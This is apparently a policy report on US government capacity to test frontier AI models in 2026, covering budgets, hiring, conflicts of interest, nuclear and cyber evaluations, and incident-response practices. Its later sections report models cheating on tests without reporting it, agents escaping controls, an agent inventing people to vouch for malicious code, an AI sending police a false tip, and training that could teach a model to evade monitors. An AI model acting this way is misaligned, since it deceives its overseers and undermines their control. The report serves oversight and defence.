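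Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment research (work on making models do what people intend) at OpenAI. The centre's weakness is that officials don't have to wait for its advice before making a decision, or explain why they ignored it.

### The request to report to the White House

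On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press published an investigation by its reporter Garance Burke, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Two former government officials told her that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. The story does not identify the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

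Critics fear that if the people who test models answer to the president's staff, the staff could soften or suppress findings that would embarrass a friendly company, or demand harsher findings about a company the president dislikes. The second danger is easy to imagine after what happened to Burns.

Others argue that the centre needs to be closer to the president, because the White House makes the decisions. An office with direct access might get its evidence read before the next dispute like the one over Mythos, and might obtain money more easily. The president's budget request for 2027 gives this view some support, as it included $27 million for the centre, almost three times its current appropriation. But officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview in the spring, so it is little evidence of what they have wanted since.

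The events of 2026 make political control the more likely result. The White House removed a director and halted publication while the centre still answered only to the Commerce Department. An informal line to the White House makes such interference easier and leaves fewer records for Congress to request.

Still, AISI is also close to the head of government, and few people accuse it of bending its results. The difference is that AISI publishes its findings, so anyone can compare them with what ministers then do. The public could read, for example, the letter its leaders sent the prime minister in November about models that companies use internally. Because the American centre publishes no assessments, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House has followed its findings, ignored them or had them rewritten. Publishing them would therefore strengthen the centre's independence more than changing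 its reporting line would.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which The White House (2026) published under the title *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents, as far as the law allows. The next day NIST updated its main page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). CAISI became CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its full name. The order does not change the wording of statutes, but it can cause confusion because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, and federal agencies now use it for the software they already have.

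Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies and had held that post for only two months. Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. He expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, on the model of risk management at the Commission and the Federal Reserve.

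Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* gives the membership, based on press reports of the group's charter:

- Vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.
- Other members: they include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Bessent.
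- Outside participants: David Sacks, who was previously Trump's chief adviser on AI, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, where the government's AI testers work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael presents model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He worries that consumer protection, privacy and civil rights will get less attention, according to the full story in La Nación. Ferguson's role weakens this objection a little, because his agency's job includes consumer protection.

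The group has 120 days to report to Trump and Wiles on AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation might do. It will also look at sectors including banking, energy, transport, farming and water. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027. If they began when the White House formally established the group, which it had done by 8 November, the report is due by early March at the latest.

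Its powers are much less clear, because the White House has released few details. Under its reported charter, the Force will examine, coordinate and recommend. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that the group will consider how the government could respond better to AI incidents under its existing authority. This suggests that the Force has no new legal powers of its own, although its members already have many. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, and the Pentagon can refuse to buy from them. It is not known whether Clayton can tell either what to do, or can demand a model or a test result from a developer.

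One of the group's tasks under its charter is to consider whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards. A recommendation from Trump's task force would probably carry more weight with Republicans in Congress than one from the centre.

Democrats want Congress to be involved. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts representative who is working with Obernolte on AI legislation, said the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. The testing centre's history supports her view, since it has had three names and three missions in three years and no statute to establish it.

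### Six times or eight times the budget?

Transformer says that AISI has "almost six times" the funding of the American centre, while the Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The two claims are consistent because they are based on different figures.

Congress appropriated $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026. The centre also had a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. Transformer puts the centre's funding at $15 million by including half of the loan, while the Associated Press counts only the appropriation.

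The two articles probably use different British figures as well. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, AISI's £66 million for 2025/26 is about $88 million, or 5.9 times $15 million, and its £60 million for the following year is about $80 million, or eight times $10 million. Neither article shows its calculation, but these figures reproduce both articles' ratios almost exactly.

Eight is the better number for the future, because a loan is not regular income and this one covered a period that ended on 30 September 2026. The gap in staff, at a little over three to one, is smaller than the gap in money.

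### What $84 million would buy

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, tried to work out what the centre would need to carry out the tasks in the AI Action Plan. It estimated the staff for each task, consulted organisations that test AI and compared its numbers with AISI's. The result was at least $84 million a year, close to AISI's budget. The main items are:

- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards
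- $13.7 million to run tests and follow AI progress in the United States and abroad
- $10.2 million to share findings, work with industry and represent the country in standards bodies
- $3.5 million to bring leading researchers into government

These add up to $52 million. The rest covers managers, support staff, contractors, computing and other overheads. Under the think tank's formula, most of the money would pay for people, and less than $6 million of the total would go to computing. The think tank estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in salary, benefits and other overheads. At that price, the centre's $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves almost nothing for computers.

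The think tank also estimated that a smaller version would cost $26 million. That centre could run basic tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and set simple standards, but it would have little time to work with industry or foreign partners. The president's request of $27 million would pay for roughly this version.

An estimate built from a list of tasks depends on which tasks are included, so someone who thinks that industry can write its own standards, or that other agencies should monitor Chinese AI, would arrive at a lower figure. The think tank also wants a larger centre and took the administration's ambitions at face value. Even so, the $26 million estimate is hard to dismiss, because it covers little more than the basic work and is still over two and a half times what the centre receives.

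The administration could close much of the gap without a new law. NIST's leaders can move roughly 70 percent of its laboratory account, which is about $1.1 billion, between projects. Raising the centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9 percent of that flexible money. Other laboratories would lose the money, and their work on subjects such as measurement and materials has its own defenders. But the centre's small budget is partly the executive's choice, and not only the fault of Congress.

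### The bills in Congress

Two proposals would give the centre a basis in law. The more modest one, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's existing tasks into statute and allow it up to $20 million a year. The House science committee considered the bill in the last week of June 2026. Some members wanted far more money, but a House rule stops a bill from assigning an agency more than the ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The president had asked for $7 million more than the ceiling.

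The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan drafted, would authorise $100 million. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow its advice. The draft would also override some state AI laws, which most Democrats thought went too far. By the summer that dispute had almost ended the bill's chances of passing in the current Congress, so Obernolte and Trahan tried to pass parts of it separately.

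Even if a bill of this kind passed, the money would have to come from a separate appropriation, because an authorisation only sets out what Congress may spend on an agency.

Lawmakers have also discussed moving the centre. It is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote business, and that aim may conflict with warning that an American product is dangerous. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and nuclear weapons expertise, while the State and Defense departments know more about diplomacy and military use. Moving the centre to Defense would bring it closer to classified knowledge, but civilian companies and foreign partners might trust it less. The smaller bill would order a study of moving the centre within Commerce.

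Transformer argues that a statute would protect the centre from political pressure and help it recruit. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but one that only confirmed its present tasks would not have kept Burns in his job or stopped officials from halting publication in June. To prevent a repeat, Congress would have to limit the reasons for which a director can be dismissed, or require the centre to publish its assessments with secret details removed. Congress could also require officials to obtain the centre's assessment before they restrict or approve a model.

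OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may want competent examiners. It may also prefer dealing with a single federal body to following different rules in dozens of states.

Five days after the midterm elections of 3 November, the centre's allocation was still $10 million a year, according to ABC News. The House bill that Vedomosti described, which includes the same $100 million a year as the Obernolte and Trahan draft, had not passed by late November. It will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it, as they have already done with the EPIC Act, a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work.

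## How can a government hire and equip people who could work at a frontier company?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic both recruit AI safety researchers in London. Most of AISI's offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to *Misuse Red Team*, its September 2026 advert for people who attack AI safeguards. A reposted copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) offers £250,000 to £270,000, and Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards Infrastructure* (2026) offers up to £325,000.

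### Pay ceilings

AISI's top salary reaches £145,000 by combining a base salary of £74,605 with a technical allowance of £70,395. The employer's pension contribution depends only on the base. The pay bands have hardly moved in two years. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as it then was, advertised a post at levels 5 and 6 for £105,000 to £135,000, the same range those levels span now. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reports an extra £120 million for AISI, which could pay for larger allowances. But ministers might struggle to justify paying a researcher more than the £185,000 maximum that the Ministry of Defence offered for a chief AI officer to lead a technology centre, according to City AM's *MoD looks to hire AI chief*.

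The American limit is stricter. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal staff, stops at $197,200 in 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026) shows the three highest steps capped at that figure. NIST has its own pay system, but its *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) advertised a CAISI post with the same maximum.

The median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. Shares widen the gap with government pay. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026), though a few very large awards could have pulled up that average. Even research fellows on Anthropic's temporary training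 programme receive $3,850 a week, equivalent to about $200,000 a year, which is slightly more than the top salary in CAISI's advert.

US agencies can exceed the limit by adding bonuses of up to 25 percent of salary, or 50 percent with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Total pay can't exceed the top of the scale for senior officials, which is $253,100 according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). Paying more requires a further exemption, called critical position pay. If all 28 technical employees that the American centre can afford earned the maximum salary without bonuses, raising their pay to $253,100 would cost an extra $1.6 million a year. Raising it to $500,000 instead would cost an extra $8.5 million a year.

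Governments don't have to match company pay, because some people will accept less. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the red team at the AI Security Institute (AISI), chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI offers early access to several companies' models, freedom to publish and a chance to influence ministers. By May 2026 it had about 100 employees. Keeping staff can be harder. AISI's *Careers* page now describes its chief scientist and research director as "former", and in October AISI was inviting interest in the research director's job.

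### Months to hire and longer to clear

CAISI can skip part of the normal hiring procedure. Its official notice for one post, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, uses "direct-hire authority", which means that officials don't have to score and rank applicants or give preference to veterans. But even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues. The report, a joint project of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Institute for Law & AI and Cambridge ERA, studied how the US government could bring in experts during an emergency.

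Security clearance can take longer. In the United States, a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material can take six months to over a year. Only citizens qualify, which excludes many of the AI experts who live in the country. Past drug use may disqualify others or put them off applying. If hiring and clearance ran one after the other, someone on a two-year contract could spend nine months or more waiting to see the most secret material.

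According to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, CAISI restricts some posts to citizens before clearance is considered. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas. However, the middle levels of British clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who has just moved from California to London can therefore test safeguards, but may have to wait ten years to read the most sensitive intelligence about who wants to break them.

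Recruits who leave a frontier company stop seeing its unreleased models and failed experiments, so their knowledge goes out of date. Early access to finished models only partly makes up for this. That is an argument for short "tours of duty" in government, which White House science adviser Michael Kratsios recommended to Congress in July, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

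### Short contracts and borrowed staff

The US government has several legal routes for bringing in outsiders temporarily, and each has a catch:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits and share the cost with them, but it excludes companies.
- Expert and consultant appointments are open to company employees, who then may not do work that regular staff already do.
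- Schedule A appointments allow a wider range of work, but there is no mechanism for sharing the cost.
- Special government employees can keep their private jobs, but may serve no more than 130 days a year.

The Pentagon can also borrow people from companies through an exchange programme. Mahmood wants Congress to extend it to AI posts in other agencies. AISI accepts secondments too, and its 2024 advert offered terms of 12 to 24 months.

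Short terms keep knowledge fresh but create a constant need for recruits. If everyone on a team of 48 stays for two years, the team must replace 24 people a year. With four-year terms, the longest that CAISI's notice allows, it must replace 12. Temporary staff can also be easy to dismiss. In February 2025 the administration dismissed some Presidential Innovation Fellows, experienced technologists who join the government for a year, according to a Wired report cited in FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*. The programme placed two of its 17 new fellows at NIST in 2026.

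The US Tech Force is a much larger attempt. OPM announced in December 2025 that it would recruit about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. According to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*, OPM vets the applicants and sends several agencies the same list to choose from. Companies also nominate managers, who take unpaid leave to serve.

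More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the Tech Force in its first month, but the government was slow to put them to work. By May 2026 it had made about 200 hires, of whom around 10 had started (FedScoop, *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*). By mid-November the Tech Force had about 500 engineers (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026). The government had lost more than 16,500 people in IT roles since Trump took office, so the Tech Force has replaced about 3 percent of them.

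Agencies pay the recruits' salaries. Mahmood proposes that Congress give OPM $50 million to cover a third of the cost, which implies a total cost of about $150,000 for each of 1,000 people. Most of the early candidates were software engineers and data scientists. They can help a department use AI well, but few are likely to have the specialist experience needed to test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks.

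### A reserve for emergencies

In an emergency, a government would need far more experts than a testing centre can keep on its payroll, for example if thieves stole a model's weights or an AI agent escaped its controls and spread across networks. The Institute for Law & AI and its partners argue that the government should be ready to bring in outside experts within days or weeks.

Their most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Experts from companies, universities and non-profits would get security clearances in advance and train together regularly. In a crisis, the government would call them up as special government employees, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. The White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST could run the corps.

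A reserve costs little in a year without an emergency. If 200 reservists were paid at a rate of $500,000 a year and trained for ten of the year's 260 working days, their pay would come to about $3.8 million, compared with $100 million for employing them full time. An emergency that required all of them for 60 working days would add about $23 million. Clearances, management and exercises would cost extra. Mahmood suggests $100 million for a similar reserve at the Pentagon, including pay and clearances.

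O'Brien and colleagues also recommend "zero-hour" contracts, under which the government pays experts a retainer to be available immediately. Agencies could avoid some hiring rules by adding emergency clauses to existing contracts. New contracts with several suppliers take a long time to set up, so officials would have to sign them well before a crisis.

The third proposal is to speed up clearances. Agencies could hire more investigators, run separate background checks at the same time and accept each other's clearance decisions. They could also issue more interim clearances and ask about drug use over a shorter period. Interim clearance gives people access before the investigation is complete, which saves time but makes it easier for a spy to get in. It is therefore better suited to someone analysing a malfunctioning AI agent than to someone who needs nuclear weapons designs.

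A reserve may also fail when the government needs it most. If a flaw affects several frontier models, the companies will want their own experts to work on it and may refuse to release them. The reservists who know most about a faulty model may work for the company that built it. Job protection would stop an employer from punishing people who serve, but it wouldn't resolve that conflict of interest.

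### Own, rent or borrow the computers

Researchers also need computing power. Anthropic budgets about $15,000 a month for each fellow's computing, or $180,000 over a full year, which is almost as much as CAISI's top salary.

For many tests, officials can connect to a model on the developer's computers. They need computers they own or control when they study the model's weights directly or run tests that contain military secrets. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites research suggesting that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough. Meta used 16,000 chips to train its Llama 3.1 405B model.

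Protecting those chips is harder than buying them, because a computer that holds several companies' weights would attract foreign spies. The Federation proposes a core facility that has no connection to outside networks and is built to withstand attacks by hostile states, with less secure machines elsewhere for other work. It estimates that an enlarged centre, including this facility, would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. The centre would take at least 18 months to reach full capacity.

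The Energy Department's national laboratories could help sooner, since they already have supercomputers and classified facilities. A standard supercomputing facility there costs $400–600 million to build, so sharing one is much cheaper than building another. But the laboratories have their own work, so a centre with a 30-day test window needs guaranteed access to the machines as soon as a model arrives.

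| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Own a secure cluster | The government controls the tests and can protect secrets | High set-up cost, and chips that go out of date |
| Use a national laboratory | Classified facilities already exist | Competing demands for machine time |
| Rent from a cloud company | Fast, and the government pays only for what it uses | The supplier may also be a developer, and may lack adequate security for weights |
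| Borrow from the developer | The weights never leave the company | The developer may see the test questions and can end access |

Renting would suit tests of open-weight models, where theft is not a concern. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 512 chips cost about $1.1 million for 30 days and $13.5 million for a year. Borrowing works for most tests of a closed model's behaviour if the developer agrees in writing not to record the questions or train on them. The government then needs its own facility, or a laboratory's, only for secret data and closed weights. This combination costs less than owning everything, but it doesn't help if a company refuses to hand over its weights.

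### How many testers would it take?

Suppose five developers each release four models a year that need testing, and each test occupies 12 people for 30 days. Five is the number of developers that have agreements with the American centre. Of the 12 people, four test for cyberattacks, three for chemistry and biology, three test safeguards, and two look for signs that the model recognises the test.

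The 20 tests take 240 person-months of work. If holidays, illness and training leave each tester ten working months a year, the centre needs 24 people to run them. We assume it needs another 24 to build new tests, since AISI spent five months on a single cyber range. The total is 48, excluding managers and support staff. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, they would cost $16.8 million a year.

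Releases would also overlap, with 1.6 models under test at once on average. The 48 people could handle four at once if they stopped all work on new tests. If launch dates were random, more than four models would overlap about 3 percent of the time, but real releases probably cluster more than this because companies watch their rivals' launches.

If AI agents take over half of the work, and people spend a quarter of the time saved checking the agents' output, the work left for people falls to 62.5 percent of the original.

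| Tests a year | Who does the work | People running tests | People building tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | People only | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| 40 | People only | 48 | 24 | 72 |
| 20 | People and agents | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 40 | People and agents | 30 | 15 | 45 |

With agents, the centre would need 18 fewer people. But agents may also help companies release models faster, and if the number of tests doubled, the centre would need almost as many people as before.

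The result depends most on how much checking the agents need. If checking took as long as the work it replaced, the agents wouldn't free any staff. Agents could read thousands of transcripts and flag suspicious passages, but AISI has found that models cheat on tests and don't reliably report it. An agent built on the model under test might also miss that model's typical mistakes, so the centre should use another developer's model. It should also have people read a random sample of the transcripts that the agent didn't flag.

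### Whose side are the testers on?

Regulatory capture means an agency has lost the autonomy Evans described and serves the industry it oversees. Borrowing staff from companies makes this more likely, as does the prospect of agency staff later taking jobs at those companies.

The best evidence on whether officials favor companies that might hire them comes from patent examination. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to companies that later hired them, and that much of this leniency extended to other prospective employers. An AI tester whose salary could more than double at a frontier company has a similar incentive to be lenient, but AI testing is too new for a comparable study.

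The Tech Force was designed to have close ties to industry. Its 37 partner companies include Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. Partners nominate employees for temporary government service and help former recruits find private-sector jobs. Scale AI joined in June 2026, four months before it published the DualChem benchmark with the American testing centre. These ties do not prove that anyone has softened a result.

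Shares create a more direct conflict. If a tester holds $1.5 million of OpenAI stock and a bad report lowers its value by 5 percent, the tester loses $75,000. A bad report about a rival might raise the stock's value, so taking the tester off OpenAI's models wouldn't fully remove the conflict. CAISI's technical staff must disclose their finances within 30 days of starting and every year after that. Federal conflict-of-interest rules may also require officials to sell shares, and other rules restrict what they can do after leaving government.

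Money from charities needs similar care. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows a non-profit to pay part of a borrowed official's salary, and the non-profit's donors may have AI investments or strong views about AI risk. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a NIST foundation could cover a shortfall in public money. Such a foundation should publish its donors and refuse money from developers whose models the centre tests. It should also keep donors from influencing the choice of staff and tests, which would address the complaint members of Congress made in 2023 about NIST's research grants.

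Strict rules on shareholdings and later employment may exclude the people who know most. The Institute for Law & AI and its partners note that few experts will sell their shares for a few weeks of government work, especially if restrictions on their next job last longer than the work. This objection is strong for a reserve corps but weaker for permanent posts, because a testing centre can also recruit academics and recent graduates who own no shares in AI companies.

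The rules should therefore depend on the job. Anyone who decides what a test result means should sell their shares in AI companies and stay away from a former employer's models for a fixed period. A reservist could keep their shares and explain how a system works, as long as somebody without a stake writes the conclusions. Past employment alone shouldn't disqualify anyone. It can count against people unfairly, as it may have when the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher.

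## What do intelligence and security agencies add to the testing of AI?

Better pay and more computers would still leave a civilian testing centre without some of the knowledge it needs, because that knowledge is secret. Intelligence and security agencies hold much of it, along with the people and buildings needed to work on it:

- Weapons: government scientists know where real weapon-builders fail, so they can tell whether a model's answer would really help. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes work by CAISI and national laboratories on tests that use classified data to measure chemical and biological risks.
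- Adversaries: intelligence officers know which foreign groups are trying to steal or misuse AI. In November 2026 Nvidia's board opened an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted the company's chief executive, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The story came from conclusions that US intelligence officials had reached, and a company would struggle to reach them alone.
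- Vulnerabilities: the US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It can know of software flaws that have never appeared in public. A model can't have memorised those from its training data, so they make good test questions.
- Cleared staff and secure networks: testers need both before they can put a secret into a question or recognise one in an answer.

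No single agency has all of this. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute formed a taskforce called TRAINS to bring agencies together for national security tests, and by May 2026 more than ten were taking part, according to NIST.

### A nuclear test that Anthropic could not build alone

Anthropic could use university textbooks to write a nuclear physics exam for its models, but it could not lawfully obtain the answers to the most important questions. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret and limits access to people the government has cleared. Without such people, a company might not notice that its model had answered correctly. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* calls evaluating these risks "challenging" for a private company acting alone.

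Its partner was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons. They worked in four steps:

1. From April 2024, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, which means that they attacked the models to draw out dangerous answers.
2. They used what they learned to write a list of signs that separate a conversation about building weapons from one about energy, medicine or policy. They kept the most sensitive material out, so that they could share the list with Anthropic.
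3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that checks conversations with Claude as they happen.
4. Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect its secrets, so neither could simply hand over real examples. They tested the classifier on invented prompts instead, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the results, and Anthropic made corrections and tried again.

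The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Those figures are consistent only if about three-quarters of the 300 prompts were harmful. The classifier therefore missed 11 or 12 of roughly 220 harmful prompts and was tested on only about 80 harmless ones. By the rule of three, seeing no false alarms in about 80 harmless prompts shows only that the true false-alarm rate is probably below 4 percent.

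Real conversations about nuclear topics are mostly harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. At a hypothetical 1 percent, 100,000 harmless conversations would produce 1,000 false alarms. Anthropic ran into this problem when events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second program, which summarises flagged conversations as a group, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running.

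Anthropic published the classifier's scores but not what the NNSA learned about Claude's knowledge of weapons. The public still got a safeguard from the secret tests, and other companies can copy it because Anthropic promised to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Besides testing Claude, the NNSA was looking with Anthropic for ways to use it safely in top secret environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

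### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, Federal Register, 2026) gives the NSA a role in judging AI models' cyber abilities somewhat like the NNSA's role in judging their nuclear abilities. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after the first results for Claude Mythos Preview.

Section 2(d) creates a clearinghouse for software flaws. If several companies use their models to scan the same popular program, they may all find the same flaws and overwhelm its maintainers with duplicate reports. The clearinghouse is meant to divide up the scanning, confirm that the flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. The Treasury leads it with the NSA, the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps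 defend civilian networks. AI companies and operators of essential services can join voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run the clearinghouse in 2027. It also warned that attackers might target the model details and threat data that federal systems would collect under the order.

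Section 3(a) requires officials to build a classified benchmark of cyber ability and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA and several White House and defence officials. The text contains no threshold, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports a complaint from Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, that a company can decline to join the programme but cannot refuse the label. He is right about models that are already public, but the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model it has never received, so labelling one also depends on the developer's cooperation.

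Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. The developer can then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days (an earlier draft had 90) before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The 30 days count back from the first release to outside partners, which may come weeks before the public launch, though press accounts often describe the period as 30 days before publication. Because 30 days is a maximum, a week of access would also comply. The text doesn't specify whether access includes the weights, and it sets no date for models that companies use only internally.

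The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These might be banks, hospitals or power companies that use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic had already done this on its own when it gave about 150 organisations a preview version of Mythos. Being chosen is valuable, but the order contains no selection criteria. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

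Finally, section 3(c) prevents officials from using the section to require a licence. A developer can skip the whole process without breaking a rule, and section 3 does not let the NSA stop a release, whatever its tests reveal. But the clause does not limit powers outside that section, including the export restrictions that the Commerce Department used in the dispute over Mythos and Fable. A company that has watched the government take a competitor's model offline may not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary test. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

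### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the administration had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as voluntary and limited to cyber ability. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

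Some details came out anyway. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cites a Politico report that the tests would cover only the best American models and exempt cheaper ones. If that is right, the framework has a large gap, because open-weight models it doesn't cover may be only months behind the ones the NSA studies in secret.

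In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), most open-source developers had not seen the framework, and a coalition of groups from the left and right called for it to be published. The largest developers have an advantage over small ones because they know the rules and can prepare for them.

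By early September, federal agencies also faced a lawsuit over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by mid-October, according to Conner.

### When the agent causes the incident

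The agencies have been more open about what developers should do when an AI agent escapes its limits. On 16 October NIST's testing centre, CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The practices are mainly for organisations that work with highly capable agents before release, often with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

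The document introduces the term "SI control incident", which the National Law Review defines as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures that an operator uses to limit a task or keep it under human oversight. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident. The AI system itself causes the problem, unlike in an ordinary cyber incident, where somebody attacks a computer system.

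The word "implicit" in the new definition matters for cases like AISI's July incident, in which an agent invented people to vouch for malicious code. The agent broke no explicit rule, but the incident would probably still count because any reasonable operator would have expected the agent not to do that.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent steals a password because an attacker hid an instruction in a web page, a trick called prompt injection, the theft is not a control incident. A developer can see what its agent did, but an intelligence agency such as the NSA may know whether a foreign hacker directed it.

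| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Give agents only the access they need, through a monitored gateway; have senior leaders accept the risk before a run starts |
| Detect | 3–4 | Plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent strays; attack the monitors to see whether they hold up |
| Respond | 5–6 | Shut down the agent, pause similar ones, and keep the weights and logs as evidence |
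| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from verified copies; replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8–10 | Tell anyone whose systems the agent compromised; send reports to the testing centre and the NSA; inform the public where appropriate |

If an incident happens during training and the developer trains the model on the evidence to stop it misbehaving, the model might instead learn to misbehave in ways that the monitors don't notice. For the recovery stage, the agencies therefore recommend methods that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

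Most of these practices are ordinary security engineering, and they draw partly on the testing centre's experience, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to be used to judge whether a developer acted reasonably, including in contracts and lawsuits.

They offer much less to the victims. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside organisation. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip that nobody detected for 72 days. The author's company benefits commercially when customers are worried, but these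 delays support his complaint. The practices call for public disclosure "as early as feasible" but set no deadline.

### Protecting the weights

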